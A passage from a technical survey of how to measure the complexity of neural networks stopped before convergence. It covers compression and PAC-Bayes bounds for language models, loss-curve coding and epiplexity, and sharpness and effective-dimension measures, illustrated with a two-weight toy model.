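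### The guarantee belongs to the compressed copy

The bound covers only the network that the codeword describes, so Than and Phan's objection to guarantees for compressed copies applies here. It also applies to Sanjeev Arora and colleagues' well-known 2018 compression bound. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, Arora's team measures how stable a network is under noise, shows that this stability implies that a simpler network with nearly the same performance exists, and bounds the simpler network's error.

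To extend the guarantee from the compressed network to the original, we must also bound how much the two can differ on new inputs. Suppose that, for every possible input, compression changes none of the classifier's output scores by more than γ. If the compressed network gives the right class a lead of more than 2γ over every other class, the original network must choose the right class too. The original's error is therefore at most the fraction of inputs on which the compressed network doesn't achieve that lead. This fraction lies between 0 and 1, so we can apply the finite-code bound to it. Establishing γ for all inputs is difficult, because comparing the networks on the training set doesn't show how much they differ elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues took a similar step in 2018, bounding the difference between a network and a noisy version of it, but their bounds were vacuous.

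Fresh data makes it simpler to bound the original network's error. That error is at most the compressed network's error plus the rate at which the two networks disagree, and unlabelled examples are enough to estimate that rate. If the fresh examples are labelled, the bound is unnecessary because they can be used to measure the original network's error directly.

The two-weight model shows another consequence of the difference between the copy and the original when a network is underfit. If we divide the range from −1 to 1 into equal intervals and round each weight to the middle of its interval, then with one bit per weight the possible values are −0.5 and 0.5.

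| Total bits | Underfit (0.2, 0.2): slope | Underfit: excess loss | Fitted (0.707, 0.707): slope | Fitted: excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.040 | 0.106 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.108 | 0.473 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.096 | 0.563 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.250 | 0.031 |

With two bits in total, both networks round to the same network, which is worse than the fitted one and much better than the underfit one. At a minimum of the loss, a small change to the weights cannot reduce the loss, so an increase in loss shows how much the compression has damaged the network. At the underfit network's weights, (0.2, 0.2), the loss can fall while the function changes considerably. If the tolerance were a maximum increase in loss, the two-bit code would count as a perfect description of the underfit network, although its slope is six times the original's. The tolerance for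 an underfit network should therefore limit the change in outputs.

Training the network further during compression causes the same problem on a larger scale, just as moving the posterior's centre does for PAC-Bayes bounds. Many of the strongest results depend on this training because it makes networks easier to compress. Rounding the stored weights without further training avoids the problem but usually gives a longer code.

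### Guarantees for language models

Language models raise two problems for the finite-code bound. The tokens in a text are not independent of one another, and the loss on a token has no upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues solved the first by treating whole documents as the independent samples. For the second, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

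p(token) = (1 − α)·p_model(token) + α/V.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 and α = 0.1, no token can then cost more than about 19 bits.

A training set contains far fewer documents than tokens, so the code had to be extremely short. Lotfi and colleagues therefore started from random weights and trained only a vector of at most 200,000 numbers, which a fixed random projection expands into changes to some of the model's weight matrices. A receiver can regenerate the starting weights and the projection from a random seed, so the code needs to contain little more than the vector, with each number rounded to one of 11 or 17 levels.

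For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, this gave a ceiling of 12.12 bits per token for the loss on new documents, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The same model trained in the ordinary way had a ceiling of 70.76. But the compressible model performed worse on validation text, with a loss of 10.53 bits per token against 4.35 for the ordinary one, and it often produced ungrammatical text.

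Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, made the sample much larger by counting tokens instead of documents. Their proof uses Azuma's inequality, which applies to dependent sequences if each prediction depends only on what came before. Their two data sets have 9 billion and 1.2 trillion tokens. With samples that large, the penalty stays small even for longer codes, so they could use models that others had pretrained in the usual way and compress them only by rounding the weights.

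| Network with the guarantee | What the ceiling covers | Ceiling (bits per token) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained to be compressible | new documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, ordinary training, then rounded | new next tokens in training contexts | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, 2-bit | new next tokens in training contexts | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, 2-bit | new next tokens in training contexts | 6.39 | 14.97 |

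The token-based guarantee is narrower because it applies only to new draws of the next token in contexts that are already in the data. The second paper defends this quantity by pointing out that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens. An estimate of it for GPT-2 models of several sizes also had a correlation of 97.9% with their accuracy on other tasks. The bound reflects more than simple word statistics. A model that predicts each token only from the one before it has a bound of 10.5 bits, and predicting from the previous four tokens raises the bound to 22.4 bits because the table of counts takes so many bits to write down.

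The larger LLaMA2 model has the higher ceiling, although its training loss is lower. With two bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root term is about 0.20 for the 70-billion-weight model and 0.06 for the 7-billion-weight model, before it is multiplied by the range of the loss. Like PAC-Bayes bounds, the ceiling combines fit and code length, so it does not rank networks by complexity.

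*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the subject of underfit networks. A common rule is that, for a fixed computing budget, a model reaches the lowest loss when it trains on about 20 tokens per weight. Under the scaling law behind this rule, more data would lower the loss further, so compute-optimal models are underfit by design. To follow the rule, Finzi and colleagues took most of their *Pythia* checkpoints from the middle of training. They left out the model with 12 billion weights, the only one whose checkpoint came from the end of its run, because rounding its weights to four bits damaged it too much.

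Their bound applies to a rounded and smoothed copy of each checkpoint, again for new next tokens in training contexts:

loss of the copy ≤ training loss + 𝒞·ln V + Σ√𝒞 + √(2𝒞) + rounding gap.

Here 𝒞 is the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible term. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the rounding gap is how much rounding increases the training loss. In a typical case with three bits per weight, the added terms total about 1.8 nats, on top of a training loss of about 2, whereas guessing gives a loss of 11. The ceiling falls as the models get larger because both Σ and the rounding gap shrink.

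The complexity term does not shrink, since the rule fixes the number of tokens per weight and the experiment fixes the number of bits per weight. At four bits per weight, a model's code length in bits is four times its parameter count at every checkpoint. The guarantee is valid for underfit networks, but its complexity term can't show what training has changed.

### Reading a code length off the loss curve

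Finzi and colleagues also calculate a code length that does change during training. The sender transmits the data, and the receiver reproduces the training. This idea goes back to work by Jorma Rissanen and Philip Dawid in 1984, and Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier described it for deep networks in 2018.

A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, which takes −log₂ p₀(x₁) bits, where p₀ is the untrained network's distribution. The receiver decodes the token, and both sides train on it in the same way, so their networks stay identical. They repeat this for each later token. By the end, the receiver has the whole data set and the trained network. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses on each token just before training on it, which is the area under the loss curve.

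That total also covers the unpredictable part of the data. To isolate the network's share, one subtracts the cost of encoding the same data with the final network:

estimated bits in the network = Σₖ [ loss of network k−1 on token k − loss of the final network on token k ].

On a plot, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. It is zero for an untrained network, and we can calculate it wherever training stops. Suppose the loss averages 10 bits per token over the first million tokens, 6 over the second million and 5 over the next two million. If training stops after two million tokens, the estimate is (10 − 6) × 1 million, or 4 million bits. If it stops after four million, the estimate is (10 − 5) × 1 million + (6 − 5) × 1 million, or 6 million bits.

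If the loss falls as a power of the number of tokens D, with exponent β, the estimate grows like D^(1−β). Finzi and colleagues use a published value of β = 0.37, so twice as much data gives about 1.5 times as many bits, and the information in the network grows more slowly than the data. For the *Pythia* checkpoints, however, the estimates are larger than the length at four bits per weight, and should fall below that length only at about 20 to 30 billion weights.

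The estimate also depends on the path training took. If a run with a smaller step size needs twice as many tokens at each stage to reach the same final loss, its estimate is 12 million bits instead of 6 million. The two runs might still end with the same function, and the larger estimate would then reflect only slower learning.

A more basic weakness is that the subtraction doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit on the network's description length, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The area under the curve is an upper limit on the description length of the data and the network together. Getting an upper limit on the network alone would require subtracting a lower limit on the length of the data given the network, but the final network's loss gives an upper limit on that length.

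They recommend a different method, requential coding, when rigour matters. A student network trains on tokens generated by a series of teacher networks, usually the checkpoints of an ordinary run. The receiver does not need any particular token, only a random draw from the teacher's distribution, and the cost of sending such a draw is close to the KL divergence between teacher and student. Wherever the two already agree, the cost is nearly zero, so randomness in the text adds almost nothing to the code. The student's code length is approximately

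Σᵢ KL(teacher at step i ‖ student at step i).

This is a true code, up to small overheads, but *Requential Coding* (2026) makes clear that it describes the student. If an existing checkpoint is used as the teacher, the result is a code for a network that imitates the checkpoint. The method is typically 2 to 10 times slower than reading the loss curve. The code still includes information that the student learned early and later lost, so it may overstate what the final network contains.

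### Epiplexity: structure that a limited budget can extract

The same 2026 paper uses these codes to define epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Take a data set X and a time limit T. Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data sets, and can also generate samples, within that limit. The best program P* minimizes the total length of a two-part code:

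P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }.

The epiplexity of X is the length of the best program, |P*|. The remainder, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the program can't predict. A long string of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes the uniform distribution and a longer one does no better. A repeating pattern has little entropy and little epiplexity.

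The time limit distinguishes this definition from older ones. A pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. With unlimited time, the string can be described very briefly by the generator and the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for programs that run in polynomial time, the string's entropy is nearly maximal and its epiplexity is nearly constant. They also prove that, if certain cryptographic functions exist, there is data whose epiplexity grows without bound, although the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic in the length of the data.

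Nobody can search all programs, so the experimenters search only neural networks. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying it to the data takes 2N more per token. Within the compute budget, the experimenters vary the model size, the amount of training and settings such as the step size. They look for the shortest combined code for the network and the data, and the length of the network's code is their estimate of the epiplexity. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, but the two usually rank data sets similarly.

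The first experiments used cellular automata, simple rules that repeatedly update a row of 64 cells. A language model had to predict the row after 48 updates. With rule 15 the loss fell quickly to its best value, and with rule 30 it never fell, so both rules had low epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity was high.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote out chess games either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it solved chess puzzles as well as models trained on the first order, and were much more accurate at judging which side was ahead. The models with the higher loss had apparently learned more about chess, which could not have been inferred from the losses alone.

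Of the code-based measures, epiplexity accounts most directly for unfinished training. The receiver rebuilds the network by replaying its training, which uses up part of the budget, so the best choice is usually a network that more training could improve. But epiplexity is a property of the data and the budget. A checkpoint enters the definition only if it gives the shortest total code, and a run that stopped early for some other reason may give a much longer one. One can still compute the loss-curve or requential code length of an arbitrary checkpoint, but that length is generally not the epiplexity.

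Models do not always learn more structure when given more computing power. On rule 54, estimated epiplexity rose with the compute budget as the models learned more patterns. Past a certain budget, a model that could work through the updates one by one became the better choice, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because that model had learned the simple rule. Finzi and colleagues think such cases are uncommon in natural data. Still, we can't assume that a network is simpler because it had less training.

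### A short code proves simplicity, a long one proves nothing

The main objection to every method in this section is that a compressor can only give an upper limit on the length of a network's shortest possible description. That length, called the Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable, meaning that no program can return it for an arbitrary network. If one compressor reduces a network to 350 KiB, a better one might reduce it to 30 KiB.

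A compressed file can be far larger than the shortest description of a network. For example, an untrained network with 160 million random weights takes up 320 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, and an ordinary file compressor will hardly reduce it. But a short program and a random seed reproduce it exactly.

The difficulty is also theoretical. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for any formal system there is a constant L such that the system can't prove that any specific string has complexity greater than L. As Finzi and colleagues note, L is often no more than a few thousand, far below the information in a modern model. Nearly all long strings are close to incompressible, because there are too few short programs to produce them, but we can't prove this of a particular long string. Showing that network A is simpler than network B requires an upper limit on A's complexity and a lower limit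 on B's, and for networks of realistic size we can't prove the lower limit.

Defenders of compression can reply that an upper limit is enough for many purposes. The finite-code bound requires only a valid code, and a short code proves that the copy it describes is simple under that code, whether or not the network had converged. Applying the same compressor with the same tolerance to two networks also shows which is more compressible by that method, as in the experiment with random labels. If several unrelated compressors gave the same result, that would be stronger evidence that one network is simpler, though still not proof.

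Zhou and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average code length, over possible training samples, of a network that overfits. Such a network makes fewer errors on its training examples than on others, so its errors carry information about which examples it saw. The limit depends on the gap between training error and population error. An underfit language model that has seen most of its data only once may have almost no such gap, and then the limit is close to zero.

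## Sharpness and effective dimension: measures taken from local curvature

How far we can compress a network by rounding its weights depends on how much error they tolerate, which depends on the shape of the loss around them. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights are perturbed, and flatness is its opposite. We can calculate either at any checkpoint without building a compressor. But around an underfit network the loss falls in some directions, so we can't interpret several of the usual measures as we would at a minimum.

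### Weights that tolerate imprecision need fewer bits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argue in *Flat Minima* that flat minima correspond to simple networks. At a sharp minimum, a sender has to specify the weights precisely, while at a flat one many of the weights need only a few bits. In their code, the sender starts with the interval of allowed values for a weight, halves it, transmits one bit to indicate which half contains the weight, and repeats this until the remaining interval lies within the tolerated error. If a weight lies between −1 and 1 and can be off by d in either direction, this takes about log₂(1/d) bits. The tolerated errors of all the weights form a box around the network in weight space, and a larger box means a shorter code.

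The result depends on what counts as a tolerable error. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber use the change in the network's outputs, so the box contains only networks that compute almost the same function. They also require the training error to be below a fixed level, and say that a network above that level is underfitting. A shorter version from 1994, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, instead defines the box by the training error, which must stay below the fixed level throughout the box, so an underfit network has no box.

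We can relax the rule by letting the loss rise slightly above its current value. In the two-weight model, with slope ab and a true slope of 0.5, the code lengths for a square box are as follows.

| What limits the box | Underfit (0.2, 0.2) | Fitted (0.707, 0.707) |
|---|---|---|
| The slope may change by 0.1 | 5.0 bits | 7.8 bits |
| The loss may rise by 0.005 nats | 10.2 bits | 7.8 bits |

At the fitted network the two limits give the same box, because a slope error of 0.1 raises the loss by exactly 0.005 nats. At the underfit network they give different boxes, and which network looks simpler depends on the limit used. The loss there has a nonzero gradient, so a small decrease in both weights is enough to raise it by the allowed 0.005 nats. As with rounding, the limit should apply to the outputs. The formula for that box uses only the derivatives of the outputs, which exist at any weights.

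Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training algorithm that searches for large boxes. On a noisy two-class task with 200 training examples, where no method can get below 9.27% error, ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit. Ten networks trained with the new algorithm ended at most 0.25 points above it. Training ran to the end in both groups, so the experiment doesn't test flatness as a measure for networks that stopped early.

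### Four measures of sharpness

Later work mostly uses four simpler quantities. Two come from the Hessian H: its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The other two compare the loss before and after a perturbation u of the weights:

worst-case rise = max over ‖u‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + u) − L(w),

average rise = E[L(w + u)] − L(w), with u drawn from a Gaussian of width s.

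An expansion of the loss to second order connects them:

L(w + u) ≈ L(w) + g·u + ½·uᵀHu,

where g is the gradient. At a minimum g is zero, so the worst-case rise is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue and the average rise is about ½s² times the trace. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, often assume a zero gradient for this reason, so that measures taken from the Hessian are well defined.

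In an underfit network, the gradient term in the expansion of the loss remains, and for small perturbations it dominates worst-case sharpness. It cancels out of average-case sharpness because the random noise is as likely to point up the slope as down it.

| Measure | Underfit (0.2, 0.2) | Fitted (0.707, 0.707) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Smallest Hessian eigenvalue | −0.38 | 0 |
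| Trace | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.0110 | 0.0055 |
| Average rise, s = 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0051 |

The underfit network is twice as sharp as the fitted one when measured by the worst-case rise in loss, but about eleven times flatter when measured by the average rise. The worst-case figure mostly reflects how steep the remaining descent is, so we can infer from it that training is unfinished, but little about what the network has learned.

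The trace is only 0.08 because the upward curvature of 0.46 and the downward curvature of 0.38 nearly cancel. The trace can therefore be close to zero even when there is strong curvature of both signs. The trace is never negative in this model. It is also never negative in a plain feedforward network of ReLU units (which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise), because the network's output is piecewise linear in each weight. This is not guaranteed for other architectures.

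### How average sharpness enters a PAC-Bayes bound

The average rise is already part of the PAC-Bayes bound. If the posterior is a Gaussian centred at the checkpoint w, the first term of the bound splits in two:

E_Q[r] = r(w) + ( E[r(w + u)] − r(w) ).

The bracketed term is the average rise in training error under the noise. The distance from the prior's centre enters separately, through the KL divergence. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, conclude that sharpness alone cannot guarantee good performance and must be combined with the size of the weights. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) also treats the two as separate factors. On this reading, the KL divergence, not sharpness, is the complexity term.

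The noise width links them, and the best width depends on the curvature. Consider a single direction with curvature h, a prior of width σ and n training examples. In the Bayesian version of the trade-off, we choose the noise width s to minimize

½·n·h·s² + ½·[ s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ].

The first term is the total rise in loss over the n examples, and the second is this direction's share of the KL divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives

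s² = 1 / (n·h + 1/σ²).

In sharply curved directions, the noise is narrow and adds a lot to the KL divergence, while in flat directions it is nearly as wide as the prior and adds almost nothing. This is Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument with Gaussian noise in place of a box.

For an underfit network, the calculation can fail. If h is negative enough that n·h is below −1/σ², the expression keeps falling as the noise widens, so no best width exists. The actual loss eventually curves upward again, but we can't find where from the quadratic approximation. The bound in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) has a related limitation because it assumes that adding Gaussian noise does not lower the population loss. According to the paper, this is expected to hold for the final solution but not for arbitrary weights.

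Another common measure is 1/σ², where σ is the largest standard deviation of Gaussian noise that can be added to the weights without raising the training error by more than a set amount, usually 0.1. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes a search over fewer than 20,000 candidate values of σ, for which the union bound adds only about 10 nats.

Defining sharpness by a fixed rise in error can make it uninformative for poorly trained classifiers. With ten equally common classes, heavy noise turns a network's predictions into guesses with an error of about 0.90, so a network with a training error of 0.85 can hardly get 0.1 worse. The search for σ then has no upper limit, and the sharpness is zero whatever the network has learned.

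### Effective dimension counts the directions that data constrain

The formula for the best noise width also gives a way to count weights. Before training, the uncertainty in each direction has the prior's variance σ². Afterwards it has the variance s², so the data have removed the fraction

1 − s²/σ² = h / (h + α), where α = 1/(n·σ²).

A direction with curvature far above α counts as about 1, and one with curvature far below α counts as about 0. Adding up all the directions gives the effective dimension:

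N(H, α) = Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + α).

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) takes this definition from David MacKay's 1992 work on Bayesian neural networks. Because α shrinks as n grows, more data constrains more directions. With the prior width of 0.5 used earlier for the two-weight model, α = 0.1 corresponds to 40 training examples.

One of their experiments shows how much the effect of moving the weights can depend on the direction. They trained a network with 2,181 weights to separate two classes of points in the plane, then moved the weights along the 500 directions of lowest curvature. The move was half as long as the weight vector, yet no point's label changed. A move about a hundred times shorter, along the three directions of highest curvature, changed the boundary between the classes substantially.

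Maddox and colleagues claim that effective dimension helps to choose between models that have the same parametrization and a similarly low training loss. Among image classifiers of different widths with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimension had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss. They do not claim that it helps to choose between networks that still fit their training data badly.

Urdshals and colleagues consider the theoretical basis for estimating effective dimension from the Hessian weak even at a minimum, because the description length in singular models depends mainly on degeneracy, the redundancy among the weights, and only secondarily on curvature. For example, if the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance in some direction, the second derivative is zero and the direction adds nothing to the effective dimension, although enough data would still constrain it. The learning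 coefficient accounts for such directions.

### The count at an underfit network

The formula accepts any symmetric matrix, so nothing stops us from applying it to the Hessian of an underfit network. At (0.2, 0.2) the eigenvalues are 0.46 and −0.38, and with α = 0.1 we get

0.46/0.56 + (−0.38)/(−0.28) = 0.82 + 1.36 = 2.18.

This is more than the number of weights, even though the model has only one quantity to learn. The measure fails because the posterior variance in the second direction would be proportional to 1/(h + α), which is negative, so no Gaussian exists whose width we could compare with the prior's.

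Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix removes the problem. For the two-weight model the Hessian is the sum of two parts:

H = [ b², ab ; ab, a² ] + (ab − 0.5)·[ 0, 1 ; 1, 0 ].

The first part of the Hessian is the Fisher matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues at any weights. The second part is the error in the slope multiplied by the curvature of the output, and it produces the negative eigenvalue. This second part is zero when the network matches the truth, so the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix at the fitted network. The Fisher eigenvalues are 0.08 and 0 at the underfit network, and 1 and 0 at the fitted one.

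| α | Hessian, underfit (0.2, 0.2) | Fisher, underfit (0.2, 0.2) | Fisher, same slope at (0.04, 1) | Fisher, fitted (0.707, 0.707) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 2.18 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 5.36 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Hessian version gives meaningless values throughout, and at α = 0.38 it divides by zero. The Fisher version always lies between 0 and 1 here, as it should for a model with one quantity to learn. The Fisher version therefore remains usable away from a minimum, although it has a drawback.

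One drawback is that the result depends on α. As α shrinks, the Fisher count approaches 1 for both networks and no longer separates them. Another is that the result depends on which weights represent the function. The weights (0.04, 1) give the same slope as (0.2, 0.2), but their effective dimension equals that of the fitted network to two decimal places.

The largest drawback of the Fisher matrix is that it contains no information about whether the network is right, because it does not depend on the true slope of 0.5. The weights (1, −1) give a slope of −1, which is far worse than predicting zero, yet with α = 0.1 their effective dimension is 0.95, the highest of any network mentioned here. The Fisher version of effective dimension counts the directions in which the outputs respond noticeably to the weights, and a random network with large weights can have many such directions before training.

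Researchers usually compute only the leading eigenvalues, because finding the full spectrum of a large network takes too much computation. Maddox and colleagues use 100 for their larger classifiers. At an underfit checkpoint, this shortcut can hide that the Hessian version of effective dimension fails. Keeping only the largest eigenvalue at (0.2, 0.2) gives an effective dimension of 0.82, which looks reasonable but ignores the direction in which the loss can still fall.

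### Other quantities with similar names

Amira Abbas and colleagues proposed a different Fisher-based effective dimension in 2021. They average √det(I + κF) over a region of weight space, where F is a normalized Fisher matrix and κ grows with the number of examples, and then convert the logarithm of the average into a dimension. If the region is the whole weight space, the result describes the architecture, so it is the same for an underfit and a fitted network. A local version uses a small ball around the trained weights. The weights don't have to be at a minimum, but the result depends on the ball's radius and the number of examples.

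Intrinsic dimension, which Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced in 2018, is measured by training the network rather than by computing curvature. It is the smallest number of dimensions a randomly placed flat subspace of weight space can have while training within it still reaches a chosen level of performance. Urdshals and colleagues cite a finding that 200 dimensions are enough to adapt RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, to a new task at 90% of the performance of full training.

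Intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions training needs to reach a target performance on a given task with a given architecture. If we used an underfit checkpoint's loss as the target, the network would tend to get a low value simply because it performs badly, since a higher loss is easier to match.

Learning capacity (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) is based on an analogy with thermodynamics in which the number of training examples acts as an inverse temperature. It measures how the average fit of a Bayesian posterior changes with the number of examples, much as heat capacity measures how energy changes with temperature. This makes it useful at realistic sample sizes, where results for unlimited data may not apply. But it describes the whole posterior, and a checkpoint from an interrupted run may not be typical of it.

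### The same function at any sharpness

Dinh and colleagues raise the best-known objection to sharpness as a measure of complexity. Take a network with one hidden ReLU unit:

f(x) = b·max(0, a·x), with a > 0.

If we multiply a by a positive number c and divide b by c, the output is the same for every input. Suppose that the truth is 0.5·max(0, x) plus noise of variance 1 and that x follows a standard normal distribution. Half of the inputs are negative and contribute nothing, so the excess loss is ¼(ab − 0.5)². At any solution with ab = 0.5, the Hessian is

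½·[ b², ab ; ab, a² ],

and its eigenvalues are (a² + b²)/2 and 0.

| c | Weights (a, b) | Product ab | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | (7.07, 0.0707) | 0.5 | 25 |
| 100 | (70.7, 0.00707) | 0.5 | 2,500 |

All three networks compute the same function, so they make the same errors on new data and any measure of the function's complexity must give them the same value. But their largest eigenvalues differ by a factor of 5,000. Dinh and colleagues prove that for every minimum with a nonzero Hessian in such a network, there are equivalent minima with arbitrarily large top eigenvalues. In deeper networks, the same method can enlarge many eigenvalues at once.

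The other definitions also fail under rescaling. Rescaling can make one layer so small that a ball of radius ρ contains the point where that layer is zero. The network there is constant, so the worst-case rise in loss is at least as large as the rise from replacing the network with the best constant. If we measure flatness by the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays within a tolerance, that volume is infinite at every minimum, because the region extends along the whole family of rescaled weights. Dinh and colleagues could not extend their argument to a version of the worst-case measure in which the search is limited to a random subspace.

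A further part of their argument concerns general changes of coordinates and matters more for underfit networks. Let w = g(η) define new coordinates η for the weights. For a single weight, the second derivative of the loss in the new coordinates is

L″(w)·g′(η)² + L′(w)·g″(η).

At a minimum, L′ is zero, so the second term disappears and a change of coordinates can rescale the curvature but not change its sign. When the network is underfit, the second term remains and can reverse the sign.

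For example, a model with one weight, y = w·x, has an excess loss of ½(w − 0.5)² and a second derivative of 1 everywhere. If we write the slope as w = e^η, which covers every positive slope, the second derivative with respect to η is w² + (w − 0.5)·w. This is 0.25 at the true slope of 0.5 but −0.017 at a slope of 0.04, so the sign of the curvature at this underfit network depends on the coordinates. The Fisher matrix lacks the (w − 0.5)·w term, so at a slope of 0.04 its value changes from 1 to 0.0016 but can never become negative.

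### Adjusting sharpness for scale and symmetry

Defenders can reply that training does not produce weights as lopsided as (70.7, 0.00707), and that a fair comparison keeps the parametrization fixed. Maddox and colleagues make the second argument. Fixing the parametrization rules out changes of coordinates, but it still allows both (0.707, 0.707) and (7.07, 0.0707), so whether rescaling is a problem depends on which weights training produces. Other researchers have changed the measure instead.

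One adjustment makes the noise on each weight proportional to that weight's size. In the two-weight model, noise with a relative width of s gives an average rise of

(ab)²·(s² + s⁴/2),

which depends only on the slope, so all equivalent weights get the same value. At s = 0.1 it is 0.000016 for the underfit network and 0.0025 for the fitted one. No minimum is required. But in this model the measure reflects only the size of the output, and a network with the wrong slope of −1 gets a higher value than either of them. In practice, the noise also needs a small minimum width so that weights near zero receive some, which makes the invariance approximate.

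This adjustment can reverse a ranking. Across the classifiers of different widths that Maddox and colleagues trained, the plain measure 1/σ² had a correlation of −0.84 with test loss, while the version with proportional noise had a correlation of 0.71. They explain that the same σ per weight produces a larger total perturbation when there are more weights, so σ has to be smaller in larger networks whether or not the function is more complex.

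In many networks, normalization layers cancel the overall scale of the weights, so doubling the weights leaves the function unchanged but divides the Hessian by four. To remove this effect, *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) measures the Hessian's largest eigenvalue after scaling the weights to unit length. It calls this measure spherical sharpness and derives a PAC-Bayes bound for it.

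A more thorough approach measures flatness in quantities that rescaling cannot change. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) uses the values of paths, where a path's value is the product of the weights along one route from an input to an output. These values depend on one another. For example, a hidden unit with two inputs and two outputs has four paths, and any three of their values determine the fourth. The paper therefore uses a subset of the values that is sufficient to describe the network.

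In the two-weight model the only path value is ab, and the excess loss is ½(ab − 0.5)². Its second derivative with respect to ab is 1 at every slope. The measure is unaffected by rescaling, and it is also the same for every network in the model, including the underfit and fitted ones. Most of the difference in curvature between (0.2, 0.2) and (0.707, 0.707) came from how the weights represent the slope.

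None of these replies has settled the argument. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that a measure corrected for one kind of rescaling can still be changed by another, such as rescaling single neurons, and describes the general problem as unsolved. *Rényi Sharpness* later proposed a measure that it describes as strongly correlated with generalization, and the two-factor view of 2026 pairs sharpness with a second factor instead of correcting it. But a strong correlation among fully trained networks would not show that a measure is still meaningful where the gradient is nonzero.

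### Sharpness can settle at a value that the step size determines

Even with a fixed architecture and no artificial rescaling, sharpness depends on how the network was trained. The clearest evidence concerns full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set. Suppose the loss along some direction is a parabola with curvature h. A step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is therefore unstable whenever the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η.

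Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training real networks tends to increase the largest eigenvalue while it is below this limit of 2/η. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. With ordinary steps, it rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers at or just above that value. The training loss then fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling in the long run.

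*Self-Stabilization* (2022) describes the increase as a conflict between the gradients of the loss and the sharpness, since the direction that lowers the loss usually raises the sharpness. Oscillations in the weights can then hold the sharpness back. Let S be the largest eigenvalue, and suppose the weights oscillate with displacement x along its eigenvector. The oscillation adds about ½·S·x² to the loss. As x grows, gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving to weights with a smaller S. Once S drops below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and the sharpness starts to rise again.

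Cohen and colleagues tested the role of the step size. They trained with η = 2/200 until the sharpness had settled near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300 at iteration 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and continued until it reached the new limit of 300. A researcher who used sharpness to measure complexity would conclude that the network had become 50% more complex, although only the step size had been changed. Before the cut, the same researcher would have seen constant complexity while the loss was still falling.

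In the two-weight model, the step size can determine which of several equivalent solutions gradient descent settles at. At a solution with ab = 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is a² + b², which is 1 for (0.707, 0.707) and 1.25 for (0.5, 1). A step size of 1.8 limits this eigenvalue to 1.11, so gradient descent can settle at the first solution but not at the second. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) reports the corresponding effect in matrix factorization, where large steps lead to more evenly balanced weights even from an unbalanced start. This gives some support to the defenders who doubt that training leaves weights lopsided, but it also means that the balance comes from the optimizer.

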